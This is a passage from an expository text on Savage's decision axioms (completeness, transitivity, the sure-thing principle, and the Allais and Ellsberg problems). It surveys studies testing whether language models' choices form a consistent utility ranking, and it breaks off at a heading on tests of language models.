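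Their method of measuring probability does not need an exactly uniform partition. An observer chooses a small event and finds as many separate events as possible that the agent considers equally likely to it. This may leave a remainder that is less likely than the chosen event. If there are 16 equally likely events and a remainder, each of the 16 has a probability of more than 1/17 and at most 1/16. If *E* is at least as likely as ten of them together and less likely than eleven, *P*(*E*) lies between 10/17 and 11/16, or roughly 0.59 and 0.69. These bounds are a little wider than with an exact partition, but they narrow in the same way as the chosen event becomes less likely. Abdellaoui and Wakker recommend such bounds for empirical work.

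The new conditions also cover some cases with finitely many states, such as bets that either win or lose on one roll of a fair die. P6 fails here. A bet on three faces is better than a bet on two others, but adding the sixth face to the worse bet makes the two equal, and no event is smaller than a single face. Solvability holds because adding one face at a time improves a bet in steps, and every other bet is exactly as good as the bet at one of these steps.

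This only works with two levels of value. Suppose there is also a draw, which the agent ranks between a win and a loss, and a bet gives a draw on a six and a loss otherwise. Changing the draw to a win would make the bet better, and changing it to a loss would make it worse. Solvability therefore requires that a win on some part of "six", with a loss otherwise, be exactly as good as the original bet, but "six" has no smaller parts. Abdellaoui and Wakker state that an adapted form of solvability would allow finite cases with more levels, as long as the utilities are equally spaced. The coding agent's decision has two states and five consequences of different value, so both P6 and Abdellaoui and Wakker's version of solvability require the agent to have preferences about finer events as well, such as sequences of coin tosses unrelated to the program.

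## A complete and consistent ranking of options

Savage's first axiom, P1, requires preferences to be complete (*f* ≽ *g* or *g* ≽ *f*) and transitive (if *f* ≽ *g* and *g* ≽ *h*, then *f* ≽ *h*).

An agent can meet either requirement without the other. Suppose three engineers must choose between designs A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If the group decides by majority vote, it can compare any two designs, but it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. If it instead prefers one design to another only when all three engineers agree, its preferences never form a cycle, but in this case it cannot compare any two designs. Theorists have studied both kinds of departure from P1. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a theory could drop both requirements, but nobody has yet tested one against data.

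Deriving probabilities requires both completeness and transitivity. In the coin-toss example, the experimenter placed the probability of *E* between 10/16 and 11/16 because the agent could compare a bet on *E* with every bet on the coin. If the agent could make this comparison only when the coin bet covered fewer than 8 or more than 12 of the 16 sequences, its belief would remain an interval from about 1/2 to about 3/4, and further tosses would not narrow it much. Without transitivity, the agent could think *E* more likely than eleven sequences and less likely than ten, and no probability would fit both judgments.

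### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preferential gap, meaning that it does not weakly prefer either one. Slightly improving one option can distinguish the two cases, because an indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a preferential gap may still prefer neither.

Suppose the coding agent has two working versions of a program. *Fast* runs quickly, and *Clear* is easy to maintain. *Fast+* is *Fast* with a misleading line in its manual corrected, and the agent prefers *Fast+* to *Fast*. If the agent is indifferent between *Fast* and *Clear*, P1 requires it to prefer *Fast+* to *Clear*, because *Fast+* is better than something exactly as good as *Clear*. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between *Fast* and *Clear*, it may still have no preference between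 *Fast+* and *Clear*.

Some invented scores show how a gap can arise. Each version gets one score under a standard that stresses speed and another under a standard that stresses maintenance.

| Version | Speed standard | Maintenance standard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Fast* | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| *Fast+* | 10.2 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| *Clear* | 5 | 9 | 7 |

An agent that ranks versions by their average score is indifferent between *Fast* and *Clear*, so it prefers *Fast+*, which has the corrected manual, to *Clear*. Another agent might prefer one version to another only if it scores higher by both standards. This agent prefers *Fast+* to *Fast* but cannot rank either of them against *Clear*. It would prefer a version with a large enough improvement, such as one that scored 10 and 9.5, because that version would beat *Clear* by both standards. Two options that an agent cannot rank can therefore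 stay unranked after a small improvement to one of them, whereas any improvement breaks an exact tie.

### Why a forced pick does not show completeness

If "prefers" means only "would take when these are the only two options", an agent satisfies completeness almost automatically, because it always ends up with one option or the other. The only substantial requirement left is that it choose the same way next time. But an agent with a preferential gap can also pick an option when it has to. If a programmer tells the coding agent to submit either *Fast+* or *Clear*, it might submit whichever comes first in the list. This would not show that it regards that option as at least as good as the other.

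Forced picks can also make a consistent agent look inconsistent. The agent with two standards might pick *Clear* over *Fast+* one day and *Fast* over *Clear* the next. Together with its real preference for *Fast+* over *Fast*, these picks form a cycle, although its preferences contain none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this point about people as well as machines, arguing that a fully rational person may appear only partly rational when required to choose between options they cannot compare. When developers collect human judgements to train AI systems, they generally require such choices, without letting anyone answer that two responses are incomparable.

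### Preferences constructed on request

We have assumed so far that the agent has preferences before anyone asks about them, but Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, questioned this assumption for people. He argued that Savage's case for the axioms as norms relied on assumptions that empirical research had refuted, so its defenders could not dismiss people's violations as irrelevant. He emphasised that people construct probabilities and preferences rather than simply reading them off a ranking they already have. On his view, a subjective expected utility analysis argues by analogy, comparing a decision to a gambler's in a game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and other arguments are sometimes better.

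A language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, including the wording, the order of the options and any role the user assigns. If its answer changes with these details, an experimenter can describe its preferences in several ways. The experimenter can attribute a separate ranking to the model for each prompt, but a ranking that holds for only one prompt predicts little. Averaging over many prompts produces a single ranking, but the model may not follow it under any of them. The experimenter can also count only the preferences that stay the same under every change of wording and order, but this will usually leave some pairs of options unranked.

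An answer can still have value if a person works out the preference on the spot, since they may do so for good reasons and reach the same conclusion again. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* similarly holds that a theory of rational belief should separate well-founded assessments from arbitrary ones. A forced answer of "A" looks the same whether the preference is well-founded or arbitrary, so experimenters have to see how the answer changes under other prompts.

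### One utility function fitted to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of language models fit a single ranking. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 500 briefly described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. Each prompt described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times, presented the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

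They then fitted a random-utility model, which combines a fixed ranking with noise. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*². Whenever the language model compares two outcomes, it behaves as if it drew a utility for each from a bell curve and chose the higher. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 69% of the time. Its individual choices can form cycles by chance, but the averages always form a complete and transitive ranking. The more accurately the fitted averages predict choices, the more closely the language model resembles an agent with one ranking and some noise.

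Mazeika and colleagues found that this accuracy increased with model size. The probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. Tossing a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of their prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

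The researchers concluded that language models have value systems that emerge as the models grow. They also used the fitted utilities to infer how a model would trade one thing for another. For example, they calculated that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such inferences assume that the fitted utilities still hold for comparisons very different from those the model made.

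The basic result also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% in each of four subject areas. But the paper found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a good fit to stated choices does not establish that the same ranking guides everything a model does.

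Consistency is easy to achieve when options differ greatly in value, as three randomly chosen outcomes may. Even a crude chooser would not have cyclic preferences over an asteroid impact, a kayak and $10. Consistency in such cases tells us little about options that are close in value, where a preferential gap is more likely.

Mazeika and colleagues also reported that larger models had more complete preferences, but they measured how confidently a model chose, averaged over many pairs, which is different from completeness. An agent that is indifferent between every two options has complete preferences, since P1 allows indifference, but it would have the lowest possible confidence. An agent with many gaps in its preferences could have high confidence if it resolved each gap by a fixed rule.

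Results are mixed on whether rankings depend on the prompt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels, and also when the question followed a long software-engineering task. Assigned roles had a much larger effect. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. A good simulation should produce this difference, but it also means that a ranking measured under one role may not carry over to another.

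### Testing transitivity directly

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) looked for cycles where they are more likely to occur, using gambles from experiments on people. One set runs in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores differences in probability as small as 1/24 will choose the larger prize between any two neighbouring gambles, but may choose the better chance between the first and last gambles, which completes a cycle.

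Ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models made 60,000 choices between such gambles. Since a model can answer differently each time, Song and colleagues tested two probabilistic versions of transitivity:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time.
- The mixture model: each time, the model draws a complete ranking at random from some fixed distribution and follows it.

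Suppose a model consulted one of the three engineers at random before each choice. It would satisfy the mixture model, because each engineer has a transitive ranking. But it would violate weak stochastic transitivity, because it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Song and colleagues calculated 600 Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. They found substantial evidence for intransitive choice in only 11 cases, all in models further trained for chat or for following instructions. The test is lenient, though, because the researchers combined the results from both orders of the gambles. A model that always took the first gamble listed would choose each gamble half the time and satisfy both conditions.

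In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to compare city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. A single ranking with the same kind of noise for every option could not explain the inconsistencies in the models' answers, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

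A violation detected by this test does not always refute the random-utility model of Mazeika and colleagues. Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires an agent to choose A over C at least as often as it chooses either A over B or B over C. The random-utility model can violate this condition because it lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent then chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C only 69% of the time, even though it has a single ranking by average utility. The athlete example is more serious because a cycle among majority choices is impossible under either version of the model, however noisy the options are.

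Chawla and colleagues proposed that the models draw on several rankings, as the model that consults the engineers does. They estimated an effective number of rankings for each model and task. The estimate for Gemma 4 31B was one on every task except jokes, where it was about three. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas was nearly five, although tests on artificial data showed that the method becomes less reliable at five. If this explanation is correct, each answer may come from a ranking that satisfies P1, even though no single ranking predicts the next answer.

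A related problem affects numerical judgements. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models' estimates of what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. Because these estimates concerned someone else's preferences, the finding is more relevant to models as advisers than to the models' own preferences.

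### Labels, dominated options and irrelevant alternatives

Models look much more consistent when the options differ in only two numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B, choices between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation as a measure of risk. The models answered without reasoning first.

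Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Among cases where the first two choices implied an answer to the third, the rate of transitive choices ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for several models. Buchanan and Foster first averaged over both orders of presentation to remove any advantage a portfolio gained from its position.

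That correction mattered, because most models were very sensitive to labels. Buchanan and Foster measured this by offering the same portfolio as both option A and option B. Their index is 1 for a model that chooses each letter half the time and 0 for one that always chooses the same letter. Ten of the twelve models scored below 0.3, and several scored almost exactly 0. This does not necessarily violate P1, since an indifferent agent can break ties however it likes. But a bias toward one label could also decide a choice between different portfolios that are nearly equally good.

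The models also responded to irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse in both return and risk than the original two, and checked whether the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed. On their index, 1 means no change, and the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Such a change can leave the order of the two portfolios intact, and Buchanan and Foster found that the order was more stable than the strength of preference. The result is therefore a greater problem for anyone who uses choice probabilities to measure how much a model values something than for anyone who uses only the order.

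Buchanan and Foster also reported a completeness index, on which most models scored close to 1. The index measures only how likely a model is to answer with one of the permitted letters, so a model could score perfectly by answering "A" to every question.

### Value ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's choices respond sensibly when an option gets better. They started with outcomes from the collection of Mazeika and colleagues, which they counted as 510. For each suitable outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, forming a seven-step ladder. In an example from MINT Lab, the group behind the study, the original outcome is "A human is happy for ten minutes", which is the fourth step. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than any the person has known.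 People revised some of the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the steps were in a clear order, which left 100 ladders.

The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. They ran 20 trials for each pair, ten in each order, so each model made about 420,000 choices. For each ladder and alternative, they plotted how often the model chose the ladder's outcome at each of the seven steps. They called their main test strict monotonicity, but a curve passed if it never fell, even if it stayed level in places.

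On average, 59.5% of curves passed. The table gives results for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (writing out thoughts before answering). "Trend" is the percentage of curves with a statistically significant trend across the seven steps.

| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
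| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The pass rate did not rise steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than standard GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. The small Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the time, slightly more often than standard GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. They cautioned that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

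A curve can fail even when the model's preferences are transitive. If a model chooses the fourth step over the alligator in 18 of 20 trials and the fifth step over the alligator in 17, the curve falls, but the model still prefers both steps to the alligator. A cycle would require the model to prefer the fourth step to the alligator and the alligator to the fifth step, so the curve would have to fall below 50% between the two steps.

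Random variation can cause such dips. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a curve that passes, in which the probabilities of choosing the seven steps are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If these were a model's true probabilities and each of the 20 trials were an independent draw, the observed curve would fall somewhere more than half the time. The actual experiment had less of this noise, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer and most choices were close to unanimous. A repeated reversal there would more likely reflect the wording of a step. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not distinguish between some neighbouring steps.

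They also checked whether the failures were only small dips. The closest-fitting curve that never reversed direction explained on average about 93% of the variation in the observed choices. They then used 80% of the pairs of steps and alternatives to predict choices in the remaining 20%. To score the predictions, they calculated how often a trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome received a higher predicted probability than one in which it did not. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the steps at random. So the models respond to improvements, and the failures do not mean that their choices are arbitrary.

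The trend results also suggest caution about the benefit of reasoning. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant trend. A model that gives the same answer at all seven steps passes the main test, so some of the higher pass rates may come from curves that are flatter rather than better ordered. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was notably flat. For the base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text, just 10.1% of curves passed, although 87.4% had a significant trend. The researchers read this model's probabilities directly, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

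### What can be learned about completeness

The results above are evidence about whether models choose consistently when they have to choose. They are much weaker evidence about completeness, because the experimenters mostly excluded the answer that would reveal a gap in the ranking.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were one of these two neutral replies. A ranking of a model's values based only on its other answers matched its forced choices in concrete dilemmas better than a ranking based on forced comparisons of the values. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that the forced comparisons had mixed firm preferences with arbitrary picks.

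But a neutral answer does not establish a preferential gap. An agent that answers "Equal Preference" is reporting indifference, which is compatible with complete preferences. "Depends" may be the right answer to a vague question about truth and privacy, because even an agent with complete preferences could want to know which truth and whose privacy are at stake. Abstract values lack the detail of Savage's acts, which specify every consequence the agent cares about.

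The absence of neutral answers also doesn't establish that a model's ranking is complete. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models descriptions of someone's preferences and asked them to compare two bundles of goods. When the description left the bundles incomparable, the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide". They answered every matched question correctly when the description settled the comparison. A model that misses gaps in preferences described to it may also fail to report gaps in its own.

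The test of slight improvement does not rely on such reports. Mazeika and colleagues came close to running it on GPT-4o. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpreted the repeated "A" as indifference, and found that utilities fitted choices better when they treated such cases as ties. But a preferential gap would produce the same pattern, because a large improvement can overcome it. A more informative test would raise the sum only to $3,100. If GPT-4o prefers $3,100 to $3,000 but still answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car, it cannot have been indifferent between the car and $3,000, unless it violates transitivity.

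Ladders could supply the same evidence on a larger scale. Opus 4.6 put the steps of a ladder in the right order in more than 98% of direct comparisons, yet its choices between those steps and outside alternatives changed little from step to step. This could be because its ranking has gaps, or because the alternatives were much better or much worse than the whole ladder. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to test whether a clear improvement still leaves the model's choices unchanged when the ladder and the alternatives are closely matched.

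Even this test requires many trials when choices are noisy. If a small improvement raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 52%, it takes about 2,500 independent trials for the difference to reach two standard errors. An experimenter who sees no change after 20 trials cannot tell a preferential gap from a slight preference. Some researchers have proposed training agents to have preferential gaps, and a test like this could show whether the training had worked.

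## The sure-thing principle and unknown probabilities

The sure-thing principle, P2, lets an agent comparing two acts ignore every state in which they have the same consequence. Suppose the coding agent must merge its sixth change now or test it first, and the server that publishes programs may be down today.

| Option | Server works, no bug | Server works, bug | Server down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
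| Merge at once | six changes | broken program | nothing published |
| Test first | six changes, an hour late | five changes, an hour late | nothing published |

P2 requires the agent's preference between the two options to depend only on the first two columns. If both entries in the last column were changed to "yesterday's version published", the agent would still have to prefer the same option.

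Savage motivated the principle with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing who will win. P2 captures this idea without mentioning knowledge, which Savage left out because it would have required further postulates.

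The reasoning fails if the choice affects which state is true. A student might argue that they will either pass or fail, and that a free evening is pleasant either way, so there is no point in studying. But studying makes a pass more likely. Similarly, if untested code could bring the server down, "server down" would not be a suitable state. The table would instead need states that describe how the server would respond to each option.

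Equal entries cancel in the expected-utility formula, so an agent that violates P2 cannot be maximising expected utility. P2 also gives meaning to a preference "given *E*". If the coding agent preferred merging when the covered entries were "nothing published" and testing when they were "yesterday's version published", it would have no definite preference between the two given that the server works. Savage used such conditional preferences to define conditional probability, which an agent needs in order to learn from evidence by Bayes's rule.

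### Allais's problem

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais presented Savage with a pair of choices, and Savage's first answers violated P2. Savage later restated the problem as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
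| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because Gamble 1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because both will probably pay nothing and the drop in the chance of winning from 11% to 10% seems small when the prize is five times as large.

With the last column covered, Gamble 3 looks exactly like Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 exactly like Gamble 2. People who choose 1 and 4 are therefore responding to tickets 12 to 100, although these tickets never distinguish the two gambles on offer. No utility function fits their choices. The expected utility of Gamble 1 minus that of Gamble 2 is

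0.11*u*($500,000) − 0.10*u*($2,500,000) − 0.01*u*($0),

and the difference between Gambles 3 and 4 is the same. If it is positive, the agent should choose 1 and 3, and if it is negative, 2 and 4.

Savage admitted that he had immediately preferred Gambles 1 and 4 and still felt drawn to them. But he reasoned that if the ticket was between 12 and 100, his choice would make no difference in either situation. So he considered only tickets 1 to 11, where the choice in both situations is whether to give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred to keep the gift, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

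Savage described this switch as correcting an error, and compared it to buying a car. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, which seems small next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio for it. The price of the car is common to both options, like the prize on tickets 12 to 100, and it had distorted his view of the difference between them.

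Savage's reasoning will persuade anyone who agrees, on reflection, that the shared column is irrelevant, but Allais did not agree. In a passage quoted in *A Million for Sure*, he wrote that people accept the axiom because "they do not realize all the implications", some of which might be quite irrational in certain psychological situations. In Gamble 1, the prize on tickets 12 to 100 completes a guarantee. If a guarantee has value beyond that of its parts, an agent that ignores the last column overlooks something it cares about. The price of a car completes no such guarantee, so Savage's car analogy assumes part of what he needed to show.

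Even a firm preference for Gambles 1 and 4 does not prove that P2 is at fault. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi could explain the pattern by dropping the assumption that any two options are comparable. On Levi's account, the choices need not violate independence, the counterpart of P2 for lotteries with given probabilities. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the dispute on transitivity and the principle that preferences between acts should depend only on the probabilities of their outcomes.

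Another response is to describe the consequences more fully. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) uses a version of the problem in which most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. These choices satisfy independence if an outcome includes what the person would have received from the other option. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $3,000 is then a different outcome from winning nothing after turning down a 25% chance of it. Separating the two outcomes is reasonable if the agent cares about the difference, and Savage's definition of a consequence even requires it. But an observer who adds such details whenever a choice looks inconsistent will never find a violation.

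### Ellsberg's urn

The Allais problem does not call the agent's probabilities into question, since everyone agrees on the chance of each ticket. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that conflict with the agent having any probability function. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent can bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn, for a prize of $90.

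| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on red | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| on black | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| on red or yellow | $90 | $0 | $90 |
| on black or yellow | $0 | $90 | $90 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on "black or yellow" to the bet on "red or yellow". Both preferred bets have a known chance of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". This is ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar bets with unknown ones.

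Suppose that such a person had a probability for each colour, with P(red) = 1/3.

1. Preferring red to black implies that P(black) is below 1/3.
2. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow). P(yellow) cancels, so P(black) must be above 1/3.

No number is both below and above 1/3, and changing the utilities cannot remove this contradiction because every bet has the same two prizes. The choices also violate P2, which requires the same preference in both pairs, as it did for the bets on the three-horse race.

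Such choices are common in experiments, but *Ever since Ellsberg* found that, overall, people's choices were as consistent with expected utility under unknown probabilities as under known ones.

### Reasons for departing from P2

Ellsberg thought these choices could be rational, and Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, agrees, at least when the stakes are high enough. One reason comes from the urn. Black and yellow balls total 60, so any shortage of black balls is matched by a surplus of yellow ones. Adding a prize on yellow to a bet on black therefore removes all doubt about the chance of winning, while adding the same prize to a bet on red introduces doubt. Someone who covers the yellow column cannot see that the shared prize affects the two bets differently.

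*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), argues more generally, in Formenti's summary, that when evidence does not favour any particular probability, it may be more rational to admit this than to adopt one for the sake of coherence. Suppose a doctor must choose between an old drug, which has cured half of many thousands of patients, and a new one that nobody has tried. The doctor might assign both a 50% chance of success, but the first number is based on evidence and the second only reflects ignorance. Savage's theory treats the two alike because, as Pawitan and Lee note, it does not distinguish between objective and subjective probability. The axioms would also permit a probability of 10% or 90% for the new drug, as long as the doctor's other preferences were consistent with it.

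Gilboa and Schmeidler had proposed a way to make decisions without a single probability in 1989. In their theory, maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set *C* of probability functions and values each act by its lowest expected utility over that set:

*V*(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)).

Suppose an agent considers it plausible that Ellsberg's urn contains any number of black balls from 20 to 40, and that its utility equals its payoff in dollars. The urn holds 90 balls and the prize is $90, so each winning ball adds $1 to the expected payoff.

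| Bet | 20 black, 40 yellow | 40 black, 20 yellow | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on red | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| on black | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| on red or yellow | $70 | $50 | $50 |
| on black or yellow | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The agent prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg's subjects do. If *C* contains only one probability function, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A maxmin agent can therefore violate P2 when the odds of a bet are unknown and still maximise expected utility whenever they are known.

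The theory has its own arbitrary element, the choice of *C*. It gives full weight to an urn with 20 black balls and none to one with 19. Formenti describes several theories that avoid such a sharp boundary. In the smooth-ambiguity model, for example, the agent assigns a probability to each possible composition of the urn and dislikes bets whose expected utility varies greatly between compositions.

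An agent with a set of probabilities could also keep P2 and give up completeness. It would prefer one bet to another only if the first had a higher expected payoff under every composition it considered plausible. In the table, the bet on red is better than the bet on black if there are 20 black balls and worse if there are 40, so the agent has no preference between them. It has none between the last two bets either. This agent satisfies P2 because a shared prize cancels within each composition. If it had to choose, it might always take the bet with known odds, and its choices would then be the same as those of an ambiguity-averse agent.

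Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends choices like those in the Allais problem, where the probabilities are known. Buchak argues that a rational agent may care not only about an act's average utility but also about how its possible results are spread out, for example by giving special weight to the worst one. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, the agent starts from the utility of the worst consequence and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. For three consequences, from worst to best,

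*V* = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + *p*₃) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² is cautious, because improvements that are less than certain count for less than their probability. Let $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. The four gambles then have these values:

- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 ≈ 0.985
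- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 ≈ 0.012
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015

The agent chooses Gambles 1 and 4. To predict its choices, an observer would need to know *r* as well as the agent's probabilities and utilities.

### Updating and the value of information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) object in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, so is behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding free information. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides, since it can always ignore it.

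Suppose instead that the maxmin agent holds the bet on "black or yellow", which it values at $60. Before the agent sees the ball, a bystander offers to tell it whether the ball is yellow. The agent may then exchange its bet for the one on "red or yellow".

1. If the ball is yellow, both bets win, and the exchange makes no difference.
2. If the ball is not yellow, it is one of the 30 red balls or one of the 20 to 40 black ones. The agent applies Bayes's rule to each composition. In the worst case the chance of red is 30/70, so a bet on red is worth about $38.57. In the worst case the chance of black is 20/50, so a bet on black is worth $36. The agent therefore exchanges its bet.
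3. Whatever happens, the agent ends up as if it had held the bet on "red or yellow" from the start. It values that bet at only $50.

If the agent foresees this, it will pay up to $10 not to hear whether the ball is yellow. The cautious agent in the Allais example has a similar problem. It prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but if it learned that the ticket was between 1 and 11, it would value the certain $500,000 at 1 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000 at about 1.24, so it would want to switch to Gamble 2.

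An agent could avoid the problem by sticking to its original bet after learning that the ball is not yellow. But its choice would then depend on which bet it had held earlier, even though the evidence and the remaining prizes were the same. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs influence a decision. They also argue that the sets of probabilities in such theories are a poor model of belief, because the theories lack a useful account of how evidence should change those sets.

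A defender of maxmin can accept some of these drawbacks. Refusing information is sensible for an agent that expects to use it in a way it now considers a mistake. But an agent that satisfied P2 would not expect this. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that must act repeatedly and learn as they go. The argument from evidence is most convincing when an agent makes a single decision about something unfamiliar.

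Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit misapplied. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged them in their own favour, so avoiding such bets is often wise. If the experimenter could change the contents of the urn after seeing which bet the agent chose, both usual preferences would be consistent with expected utility, because the colour of the ball would depend on the choice of bet and the colours alone would not be suitable states.

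### Tests of language models

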